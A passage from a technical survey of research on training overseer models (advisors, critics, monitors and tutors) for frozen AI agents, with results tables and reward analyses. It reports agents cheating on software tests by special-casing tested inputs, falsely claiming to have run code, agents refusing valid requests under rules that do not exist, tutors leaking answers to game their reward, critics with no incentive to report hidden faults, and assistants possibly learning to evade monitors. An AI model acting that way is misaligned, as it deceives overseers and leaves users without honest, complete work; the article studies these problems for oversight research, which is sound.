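Putting the average step counts into this formula gives an expected reward of about 0.47 without an advisor, 0.44 with the untrained one and 0.50 with the trained one. The untrained advisor saved slightly more steps, but the loss of successful fixes outweighed that saving. It typically wrote a long plan, guessing at the fault and proposing code. After training, it responded to the same fault by advising a search of the files for one word. Simply telling Gemini to be efficient made no measurable difference.

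Fixed prompts did worst when the right behaviour depended on the user. In one test, five named users each wanted reviews of a certain length, and only the reward reflected those preferences. The trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score to 0.94 out of 1, while GEPA barely improved on the unadvised model. A prompt that listed every user's preference also did worse than the advisor. With 100 users, such a list scored 0.63, almost the same as no list (0.62), while the advisor scored 0.85. The advisor's own prompt told it to think about length. Without that hint, it reached the same score in the five-user test but needed 20 passes through the data instead of five.

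### Moving an advisor to another model

Because the advice is ordinary text, an advisor trained with a cheap model can also advise an expensive one. The next table covers most of the transfers Asawa and colleagues tested, all without further training. Fewer steps are better in the two repair rows.

| Task | Trained with | Tested with | No advisor | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax (%) | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
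| Kalamang | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Repair (steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Repair (steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The paper's abstract reports a 27.4% improvement for the tax result, which is a relative gain equal to 18.4 percentage points. It also reports a 24.6% reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but the reduction calculated from the step counts is 17%. The 24.6% figure matches the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the advisor trained with.

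The Kalamang rows suggest that advice loses value as the primary agent learns more on its own. The same advisor added 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini's score and 1.6 to GPT-5's. On tax, though, the stronger model gained more, perhaps because it followed the advice better. With 25 test problems, it's hard to be sure.

The method produced no significant gain for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues think their 7B advisor could not improve a model already so well trained in mathematics, although WST reported large gains on that benchmark with a 7B student. Training the primary agent directly works better where it is possible. On Kalamang, a 3B advisor raised a 7B Qwen model's score from 31.2 to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from direct reinforcement learning, which raised it to 42.4.

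Asawa and colleagues lacked the resources to average each reward over several replies from the primary agent, so they used only one. Reviewing a first attempt doubles the calls to the large model when the system is in use, but in training the researchers could collect the first attempts once and reuse them.

### When advice is worth giving

The untrained tax advisor lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. It must have spoiled at least about a fifth of the answers that would have been right, and more if it also corrected any wrong ones. An advisor must therefore be able to withhold advice when it would do harm.

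The trade-off resembles a critic's choice between approving and rejecting an answer. Suppose the agent will succeed with probability $q$ if the advisor stays silent. Advice rescues a failing course with probability $r$ and derails a good one with probability $d$. Giving advice changes the chance of success by

$$(1-q)\,r - q\,d,$$

which is positive when

$$q < \frac{r}{r+d}.$$

If advice also adds delay or computation, and this is as bad as lowering the chance of success by $c$, the threshold falls to $(r-c)/(r+d)$. For example, if $r = 30\%$ and $d = 10\%$, the advisor should speak whenever the agent's chance of success is below 75% if $c = 0$, or below 70% if $c$ is two percentage points. If instead $r = 10\%$ and $d = 30\%$, the threshold would be 25% with $c = 0$.

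If 80 of 100 decisions would turn out well without help, then at the first pair of rates, advising on all 100 rescues six and derails eight, for a net loss of two. If the advisor instead advises on only 25, of which 15 were going wrong and 10 were going right, it rescues 4.5 on average and derails one. This is a net gain of 3.5, even though the advice itself is no better.

During a long task, the advisor can also wait. At $q = 70\%$, speaking now gains two percentage points. If one more turn would reveal for certain whether the agent has gone wrong, the advisor could speak only in those cases and gain nine points, minus the gain lost to errors that become irreversible during that turn. Waiting is better unless more than 78% of the errors become irreversible. Real advisors never get such certain evidence, but the example shows why weakly justified advice can often wait and why the moment before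 an irreversible action is so important.

One way to time advice is to let the agent ask for it. Asawa and colleagues gave the primary agent a tool for requesting advice, which was meant to bring in the advisor only when the agent was stuck. But frontier models rarely used the tool, and because the agent was frozen, it couldn't be trained to use it more. In the main repair experiments, the advisor instead gave advice at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent needed help.

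### Checking an action before it happens

In *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rule, based on irreversibility, to decide when a critic reviews the primary agent's proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, the primary agent, worked as a customer-service agent or a travel planner. Whenever it proposed to change the company's records, such as a booking, or to make a final travel recommendation, the critic reviewed the proposal first. Claude then revised the proposal, and the program carried out the revised version. In one case, Claude was about to process a flight change with a travel certificate, against the airline's rules. The critic objected, and Claude used a gift card instead.

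Unlike the critics described earlier, this one reads a single proposed action rather than a finished attempt. It objects both when the agent breaks a rule and when the agent refuses a valid request because of a rule that doesn't exist.

The table gives success rates in percent on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and average scores out of 100 on UserBench, which covers travel planning. Claude Sonnet 4 is the primary agent throughout.

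| Critic | Retail | Airline | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 50.4 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 | 49.2 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2 | 52.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6 | 52.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 54.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 54.4 | 41.8 |

Small open models were at least as useful as Claude in the critic's role, which is encouraging for weak models overseeing strong ones. The airline results are uncertain because that test has only 50 tasks with five attempts at each. The apparent harm from Claude's own criticism is three attempts out of 250, and the fine-tuned critic's gain is ten. The retail and travel results are firmer. No test measures how Claude performs when it reconsiders its action without any criticism. The nearest comparison, in which Claude critiques its own work using examples, scored 70.6, 52.0 and 36.2.

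Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the critic without reinforcement learning. They found training tasks that Claude failed at least twice in five attempts and ran them again with the untrained critic. They kept the successful runs in which the critic had objected at least once, then trained the critic to reproduce its own comments from those runs. They discarded failed runs without penalizing the critic's comments, even if an objection had caused the failure. A critic trained this way learns what useful objections look like, but has little chance to learn which objections do damage.

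### Learning when to stay silent

*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) trained Qwen3-8B advisors for two frozen agents, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before each of the agent's responses, the advisor either writes advice or outputs a fixed phrase meaning that it has none. The program removes the advice after each response so that old advice doesn't build up in the agent's history.

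Ordinary GRPO can teach some restraint, because episodes with less harmful advice earn higher rewards. But all the decisions in an episode share one advantage, so if a booking fails after one bad piece of advice among twenty, training makes the other nineteen less likely too. AdviSD keeps the episode reward and adds a second signal for individual decisions.

The process begins when Gemini 3.7 Flash reads the whole record of an imperfect episode, including the tool results and the checks, and flags up to five decisions where different advice would have been better. It doesn't see a complete reference solution, and its corrections may use only what the advisor could have known at the time. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches for flights well but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Gemini might suggest advising the agent to look up the number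 and giving it more detailed advice about the search. Both corrections are sensible, but only the first would change the result.

To pick out the useful corrections, the advisor estimates how much its original advice affected the response. Let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of the agent's recorded response, $C^+$ the context with the advice and $C^-$ the same context without it. The score is

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(y_t \mid C^+, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid C^-, y_{<t})\right],$$

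where $\pi$ is the advisor before the update. The method keeps a correction if the size of $c$, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by inserting advice from unrelated tasks and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. In one run it was 0.41, so the advice had to make each token about 1.5 times as likely, or as unlikely, on average. If the advisor originally stayed silent, the two contexts are identical and the score is always zero, so flagged silences skip this test.

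Finally, the advisor learns from the selected corrections by self-distillation, with a copy of itself that can see the correction as the teacher.

Agrawal and colleagues also use a simplified model to explain why learning from fewer corrections can help. With self-distillation alone, training converges when the advisor's log-odds of giving useful advice equal the average log-odds in its corrections. Suppose corrections from preventable failures favour the useful advice by 80 to 20, and those from unpreventable failures are neutral. If half of the corrections are neutral, the advisor ends up giving the useful advice 67% of the time. If only a fifth are neutral, the figure is 75%. As the advisor improves, preventable failures become rarer and neutral corrections make up a larger share, so filtering them out matters more later in training.

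The next table shows accuracy in percent on 320 tasks from BFCL-v3, a benchmark of conversations in which the agent must use software tools. Each result for a trained advisor is the average of three training runs.

| Help for the primary agent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Fixed prompt from GEPA | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B advisor | 56.1 | 54.2 |
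| The same model as its own advisor | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Advisor trained with GRPO alone | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| AdviSD, all corrections | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| AdviSD, random corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| AdviSD, only low-scoring corrections | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

AdviSD beat outcome-only GRPO by 6.4 and 4.2 points here, and by 5.1 and 3.9 points on EnvScaler, a second set of tool-use tasks. Most of the gain comes from the selection rule rather than from Gemini's comments, which GRPO alone never receives. Versions that learned from all corrections or from a random selection had the same comments but barely improved on GRPO. This comparison is stronger evidence for the rule than the score $c$, which measures an 8B model's prediction of how Gemini or Claude reacts to advice, and the real effect may differ.

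Claude gained 5.5 points when advised by a second, untrained copy of itself, compared with 4.0 points with the small GRPO-trained advisor and 8.2 with AdviSD. However, self-advice requires running the large model twice as often.

In one run with Claude, the advisor stayed silent on 23.8% of its decisions in the first 20 updates and 43.5% in the last 100. The reward doesn't penalize speaking, so the increase wasn't simply a way to avoid a penalty. Gemini's instructions ask it to point out unnecessary advice, which probably explains part of the change. Removing self-distillation on flagged silences lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points across the two benchmarks and two agents.

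Agrawal and colleagues then tested the advisors trained on BFCL-v3, without retraining, on four other benchmarks. The average score rose from 74.5 to 77.2 with Gemini and from 70.4 to 74.0 with Claude. The prompts GEPA wrote for BFCL-v3 lowered every component score. Advisors also worked when swapped between Gemini and Claude. They beat swapped GRPO advisors by 3.1 points in both directions but did worse than advisors trained for the agent they were advising.

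Advice from a strong model can still hurt an agent's performance on unfamiliar tasks. Gemini solved 91.5% of a set of telephone-support problems alone, 83.6% with advice from an untrained copy of itself, and 92.4% with advice from the AdviSD advisor.

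## Overseers trained to judge, stop or predict the primary agent

An improvement reward teaches an overseer to raise the primary agent's score. People who supervise an agent may instead want an overseer to report accurately what the agent did, decide when it should stop, or help judge its work. Researchers have trained overseers for these jobs with rewards that don't require the agent to improve.

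### Predicting what an assistant will do

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* rewards an observer for answering questions about an assistant, Qwen3.6-27B. Because the two share weights, the assistant isn't strictly frozen. Users can ask the observer what the assistant is about to do or, once it has replied, what it did. The program keeps the observer's answers out of the assistant's context, so they can't help the assistant with its task.

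The observer's training begins with about 50,000 supervised examples. In half of them, it sees only a user's message and predicts something about the assistant's reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the correct answer after reading five of the assistant's actual replies. For the other half, the researchers told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and then deleted that instruction. The observer has to describe the resulting behaviour. In 15.2% of these examples, the answer mistakenly quotes a passage from a different reply.

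The next stage uses GRPO on questions with checkable answers. Some are multiple-choice questions whose wrong options describe other models' replies to the same message. Others are about how often the assistant would show some behaviour if the user's message were slightly different. The researchers sample ten replies to the edited message and compare the observed frequency $y$ with the observer's prediction $p$:

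$$r = 1 - (p-y)^2.$$

If two of the ten replies show the behaviour, $y$ is about 0.23 after a small statistical adjustment. Predicting 20% then earns a reward of 0.999, and predicting 80% earns 0.67. The reward doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is good or bad, so correctly predicting a lie earns as much as correctly predicting an honest answer. By contrast, an overseer trained with an improvement reward gains nothing by describing a failure it can't prevent.

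The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that it hadn't trained on:

- changing a moral judgement to agree with the user
- giving a wrong answer to a science question after the user mentions a harmful purpose
- cheating on software tests
- falsely claiming to be human or to have run code
- shifting a numerical estimate because a good or bad cause would benefit

They measured AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

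| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, given to the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Assistant fine-tuned for honesty | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, which reads the assistant's internal activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

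The observer's score of 0.907 appears to come from the supervised stage alone, since an appendix gives the same figure for supervised training. Reinforcement learning helped when the observer reasoned before answering, raising its score from 0.719 to 0.823. This is close to GLM-5.3's score with reasoning (0.822) but well below the observer's score without reasoning. The researchers suspect that stating a single percentage after reasoning loses information contained in the token probabilities.

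The last two rows are discouraging for anyone overseeing a closed model. Both models are larger than the assistant and learned from the same examples, but they don't share its weights. That difference can't fully explain their results, though, because GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 without sharing the assistant's weights or training on the examples.

Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor. When the researchers asked the new assistant the test questions directly, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.892, almost as high as the observer's. They don't know why. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. All these results come from a single model, and the test for cheating on software contains only 40 examples.

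### Choosing when to stop

Cui and colleagues trained a monitor, a Qwen3-8B model that doesn't reason before it answers. Its reward depends on whether the agent's reasoning would end in the right answer. If it would, the monitor gets 1 for stopping at that answer, plus up to 0.2 for stopping early, and loses 1 if it tries to continue past the reasoning's natural end. If the reasoning never reaches the right answer, the monitor gets 1 for stopping anywhere, with the same bonus. A small extra reward for continuing keeps it from learning to stop every time.

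The monitor can therefore earn a reward for recognising a hopeless attempt, but it has only a weak incentive to do so early. For example, if waiting until just before the natural end always earns 1, and stopping immediately earns 1.2 for a hopeless attempt but nothing for a good one whose right answer has yet to appear, then stopping immediately is the better choice only when the chance of success is below one in six.

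The results on competition mathematics fit this calculation. A monitor that read the full reasoning learned to stop the agent shortly before it would have stopped anyway, and was much worse at ending hopeless attempts early. Cui and colleagues then showed the monitor only the sequence of working answers and the amount of reasoning between them. In a single training run, this version saved up to half of the wasted tokens.

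Judging safety was harder. In Hazardworld, a grid game in which the agent has to avoid hazards such as lava, a monitor fine-tuned to label actions as safe or unsafe reached an F1 score of 66% at best. In the paper's most striking result, a rule-based monitor built from the outcomes of earlier games raised the agent's success rate from 46% to 96%. Whenever the agent settled on an unsafe action, it was made to take the last safe one it had considered, or to do nothing if there was none. The result shows that the agent's marked working answers are useful, but it isn't evidence that a trained model can oversee safety.

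### Deciding whether to ask and whether to look

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, add two learners to a frozen agent. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The first learner, acting for the agent, chooses whether to go ahead or ask. At the same time, the second learner, acting for the human, chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the first learner asks and the second oversees, the second can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes through.

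Both learners receive the same reward:

$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{ask}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{oversee}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. This basic reward has no term for completing the task. In a grid test, the penalty for an unsafe action was 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If oversight is certain to prevent the unsafe action, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

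The agent in that test had learned its route before the researchers placed lava across it. The human's side could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end each side was intervening on 28.2% of steps.

For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a trading account, and the user's instructions leave out something important. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played the agent and another played the human, and the reward also depended on how the task ended. Averaged over ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, while the simulated human oversaw at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones. But no humans took part, and the researchers had assigned the risks in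 advance, so the task was much easier than noticing a new danger.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent's side benefits from going ahead instead of asking, the human's side can't be worse off. When the two sides share a reward, this is true by definition. They also prove that whenever a safe pair of strategies exists, one such pair minimizes the burden of oversight, and neither side can safely reduce that burden by changing its strategy alone. However, the game also has a bad equilibrium in which the agent's side never asks and the human's side never oversees. Either action is wasted effort without the other, so neither side can do better by changing alone, however dangerous the agent's actions are. Training avoided this outcome in the reported experiments, but a guarantee that learning reaches some equilibrium doesn't rule it out.

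### Helping people find bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI's CriticGPT to help people review code. Nobody revised the code during training, so the reward had to be based on the critique itself. Such a reward can make critiques less useful for revision, as Yu and colleagues found when they trained a critic on a judge's preferences between critiques.

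CriticGPT is trained to critique code that contains known bugs. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each one, and check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts. They then compare critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one fault that a good critique should mention. A reward model learns to predict their ratings, and PPO trains the critic to earn high predicted ratings. Contractors agreed with one another less about critiques of unaltered code, and training on those comparisons produced worse critics.

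Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching CriticGPT's detection rate by only making the model larger would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute.

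However, longer critiques catch more real bugs and also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. When a model revises the code, an improvement reward counts a false alarm only if the revision then fails. A human reader may waste time on it or accept it as true. McAleese and colleagues made the balance adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

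$$\text{reward model score} + k \times \text{number of highlighted passages}.$$

A larger $k$ favours longer critiques. They tried four settings and made one that highlights about four passages the default.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and invented fewer. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they probably helped most by removing comments.

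### Weak critics of strong models

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weak model's criticism can improve a frozen stronger model's answers. The strong model answers, the weak model comments, and the strong model revises. They didn't train the critic with a reward. A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model criticised a 14-billion-parameter one on GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On AIME problems, a 1.7B Qwen3 model criticised an 8B one. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one right final answer in 1 or 16 attempts.

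| Test | Attempts | No critique | Weak critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.51 | 51.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16 | 83.84 | 90.40 |
| IFEval | 1 | 61.61 | 72.11 |
| IFEval | 16 | 77.82 | 90.76 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 1 | 71.67 | 75.00 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16 | 86.67 | 90.00 |

The AIME gains amount to two problems out of 60. The other gains are larger, but the comparison lacks a control in which the strong model revises without a critique. Each critiqued attempt also uses two answers from the strong model, while a plain attempt uses one. When both methods used the same number of strong-model answers, criticism still helped on IFEval, but the GPQA results were mixed. Four critiqued attempts scored 77.27% on GPQA, compared with 81.31% for eight plain answers, while eight critiqued attempts scored 86.36%, compared with 83.84% for sixteen plain answers.

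For each question, Jin and colleagues also looked for a critique that had led the strong model to change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused it with all sixteen of the model's first answers. On GPQA, this brought the score down to 83.33%, about the same as with no critique. On IFEval, the score was still 87.99%, about 10 points higher than with no critique, which suggests that part of the gain there comes from simply trying again.

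The researchers then trained strong models to answer as if they had received a helpful critique, so these models were no longer frozen. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A 4B Qwen3 model's accuracy on 121 other GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the last pass through the data.

Before this training, the researchers discarded critiques that led to a wrong revision. They also checked separately that each critique was relevant and useful, because a right answer may follow a vague or irrelevant comment. Checking the revised answer is even less reliable when the first answer was already right, because a worthless critique passes unless the strong model changes its answer to a wrong one.

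### When better help is not better oversight

An improvement reward uses a checker to measure success, so an overseer has no incentive to report faults that the checker misses. In one of CriticGPT's examples, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a permitted folder. The code checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name, so it would also accept a different folder whose name begins the same way. If the unit tests don't try such a path, the code already earns the full reward, and reporting the flaw can't raise it. If the agent breaks working code 5% of the time when it revises, reporting the flaw has an expected reward of 0.95, while approving the code earns 1.

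The incentive is worse when the code passes because of the fault. The cheating test in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses programming tasks whose tests no valid solution can pass. Thirty of Qwen3.6-27B's attempts passed anyway, and another model, GPT-5.5, confirmed 20 of them as cheating. In 13 of those 20, the agent had written special-case code for the tested cases. If these tests supplied an improvement reward, a critic that persuaded the agent to remove the cheat would turn a pass into a failure, while a critic that suggested the cheat to an honest agent would earn the full reward.

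Training a critic to give useful help may do little to improve its error detection, even if a critique has to find a real error to be useful. In CTRL, which tests this more directly than RefCritic, reinforcement learning on revised programs made the critic more helpful but barely improved its verdicts. Help and detection do often improve together, and in RefCritic most of the improvement in the revised answers came from rewarding accurate verdicts, but that result shows better detection leading to better help, not the reverse.

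A critique can also help without identifying what is wrong with a particular answer. When Jin and colleagues took a successful critique of one first answer to a GPQA question and reused it for all sixteen, the score was 92.42%, slightly higher than with a separate critique for each answer. The reused critique wasn't based on the other fifteen answers, so it may have helped by naming a common mistake or simply by pointing to the right option.

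Even a critic that finds real errors learns mainly from the ones that affect its reward. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". If an improvement reward had relied on those ratings, CriticGPT would have received no reward for correcting the errors. Its actual training rewarded it for finding bugs that contractors already knew about, whether or not a test would have caught them.

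Rewards for judging or predicting also miss some failures. In the Oversight Game, an unsafe action that the designer forgot to list carries no penalty, while asking about it is still penalized, so both sides learn to allow it. CriticGPT depends on the bugs contractors can think of, and the observer depends on someone asking the right question.

This argument establishes an incentive, but not how much harm it does in practice. Researchers could test this by inserting bugs, as CriticGPT did, but choosing ones that the unit tests miss. They could then train a critic with an improvement reward and measure whether it reports those bugs less often as training goes on. None of these projects ran that experiment, so it isn't clear whether such training makes a critic worse at reporting hidden faults or just fails to make it better.

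## Why overseers give away answers, and the penalties used against it

A reward based on the primary agent's success can also teach an overseer to do the agent's work for it. Suppose a student solves a problem 20% of the time alone and 60% of the time after a good explanation from the teacher. If the teacher states the answer instead, and the student is retested on the same problem with the teacher's words still in view, it can copy the answer and succeeds 98% of the time. The improvement reward is 0.40 for the explanation and 0.78 for the answer.

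If three of the four messages in a GRPO group are explanations and one states the answer, the answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each explanation gets −0.58. Even if better explanations raised the student's success rate to 90%, stating the answer would still earn a higher reward. The advantages would also stay the same, apart from sampling noise, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. An explanation earns a higher reward only if it leads the student to the correct answer more reliably than copying does.

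The teacher also has to know the answer. If it had to solve the problem itself and was right half the time, stating its answer would succeed only about 49% of the time, so an explanation that worked 60% of the time would earn more reward. Giving the teacher a reference answer as privileged information removes this limit.

### From a hint to an answer

Leakage covers more than stating the answer. Suppose the problem is to add up all the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. A teacher could offer any of these:

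- "The numbers are evenly spaced, so multiply how many there are by the average of the first and last." This names the decisive step, but the student still has to find the first and last multiples and count them.
- "There are 33 of them and their average is 150, so what is 33 × 150?" This leaves only arithmetic.
- "The sum is 4,950." This states the answer.

Stating the answer is leakage by any standard. Asking a question that leaves the student only arithmetic usually counts too, because the student does none of the reasoning the problem was meant to exercise. The same question would be fair in a lesson on multiplication. Naming the decisive step is normally teaching, but it gives away almost everything when the problem has only one difficult step.

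A post-test on the same problem can't distinguish between these messages if the student is good at arithmetic. A post-test on a problem about multiples of 7 could, because only the advice about evenly spaced numbers would still help.

Giving away the answer is harmless when only the finished task matters. A programmer who wants working code has no reason to object if a critic writes the corrected line, and an advisor that knows which tax rule applies should say so. In the extreme case, the primary agent only copies the overseer's answer and the pair does no better than the overseer would alone, but the result is still correct.

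Giving away the answer defeats the purpose when the student is supposed to reason. A tutor trained on simulated students may later teach people, who learn little from copying. The overseer may also not have the answer later. Researchers can put reference answers in its prompt during training, but the problems people most want help with don't come with one, so an overseer that has only learned to repeat the reference answer can't help with them.

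Sherpa and Eduardo respond by blocking disclosed answers or changing the test. TutorRL keeps the same test and subtracts a penalty.

### TutorRL

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tutor a frozen student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. Each problem they chose has a single numerical answer, and the student model solves it between 1% and 60% of the time. Half of the conversations begin with the student's own attempt. In some versions the tutor can also write notes that the student doesn't see, which it sometimes uses to solve the problem and sometimes to plan how to explain a mistake.

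After the conversation, the student answers the problem $K$ times, and $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the fraction of right answers. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the whole conversation. One prompt asks it whether the tutor gave away the answer, and another asks whether the tutor was helpful without taking over. The judge responds twice to each prompt, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise. The reward is

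$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}}),$$

so a rejected conversation loses $\lambda$.

In the opening example, with a perfect judge, disclosing the answer would earn less reward than explaining at any $\lambda$ above 0.38, the difference between 98% and 60%. An imperfect judge requires a larger penalty. If it rejects 70% of disclosures and 10% of good explanations, $\lambda$ must exceed 0.38 / 0.60, or about 0.63. Requiring four favourable verdicts catches more leaks but also penalises more good teaching. If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a good conversation, the tutor would be penalised for 18.5% of its good conversations. The real figure would probably be lower for the same error rate, because one model's verdicts on the same conversation tend to agree.

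The table shows results on the 500 test problems. The gain is the increase in the student's solve rate, in percentage points. A different judge from the one used in training, Gemma 3 27B, checked for leaked answers, so that a tutor would not score well merely by having learned to pass the training judge's checks. The teaching score comes from a separate reward model not used in training, and higher is better.

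| Tutor | Student's gain | Conversations with leaks (%) | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1 | 2.7 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
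| Hard penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 12.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Hard penalty, private notes | 20.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Hard penalty, no solve-rate reward | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6 | −1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

The second row shows the incentive most clearly. Without a penalty, training tripled both the student's gain and the leak rate, which reached almost 90%. Tutors trained with little or no penalty stated solutions outright or asked questions like "2+3=?", even when their prompt forbade it.

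A penalty of 0.5 removed most of these leaks and reduced the student's gain by about five points. Larger penalties generally reduced leakage further, but the tutor trained with $\lambda = 0.75$ leaked less than those trained with 1 or 1.25. If each test problem supplied one conversation, the difference between 10.6% and 18.4% is more than three standard errors, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. The table is therefore better evidence of the overall trade-off than of the best $\lambda$.

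The results also limit how much of the gain could have come from detected leaks. With $\lambda = 1.5$, leaks were detected in 5.4% of conversations. Even if every one turned certain failure into certain success, they would account for only 5.4 of the 21.2 points, leaving at least 15.8 points from conversations with no detected leak. For the untrained tutor, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, leaks could in principle explain the whole gain.

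This is good evidence that TutorRL taught its tutor something besides giving away answers, although the judge may have missed some leaks. The experiment also has no control in which the student just tries again. But an earlier LearnLM model, 1.5 Pro, raised the solve rate by only 1.5 points, so a conversation alone probably adds little.

The "hard" penalty sets the whole reward to $-\lambda$ when the judge rejects a conversation, however well the student does afterwards. At $\lambda = 1$ it led to fewer leaks than the ordinary penalty, but about half the gain. The lower leak rate may be due to how the two penalties treat groups in which the judge rejects all eight conversations. The ordinary penalty cancels out in such a group, so GRPO favours the conversation after which the student scored highest, which may be the one that disclosed the answer most clearly. Under the hard penalty, all eight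 rewards are equal, so the tutor learns nothing from the group.

Removing the solve-rate reward produced a tutor that rarely leaked answers but helped less than the untrained one. LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, had the best teaching score but helped very little. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that its training may penalise leaks too heavily for students who need direct guidance. They also trained one tutor only to imitate conversations the judges had accepted, and another to prefer accepted conversations to rejected ones. Both leaked about 36% of the time, more than the untrained model.

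On MathTutorBench, a separate benchmark of tutoring skills, the tutor trained with $\lambda = 1.25$ beat human teachers' responses 57% of the time in a test of step-by-step guidance, compared with 37% for the untrained model. The imitation-trained tutor reached 64% but lost more of its mathematical ability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.4% to 66.0%, while the tutor trained with the hard penalty scored 73.6%.

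All of these conversations were about mathematics and involved one simulated student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that truly measuring learning would require testing later whether the student can apply what it learned to other tasks. A high solve rate immediately after the conversation can't show that, even when the tutor never states the answer.

### Judges, keywords and probabilities

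A judge model can detect a paraphrased answer or a question that leaves only arithmetic to do. However, it adds at least one model call per conversation, and the tutor can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during training.

Judges can also audit teachers that haven't been trained on any reward. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 open-weight models to give feedback on failed attempts without revealing the final answer. To audit two of their tasks, olympiad mathematics and language puzzles, they kept Gemma 4 26B as the student and varied the teacher. A judge read the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's message, and decided whether the message revealed information that made the problem trivial.

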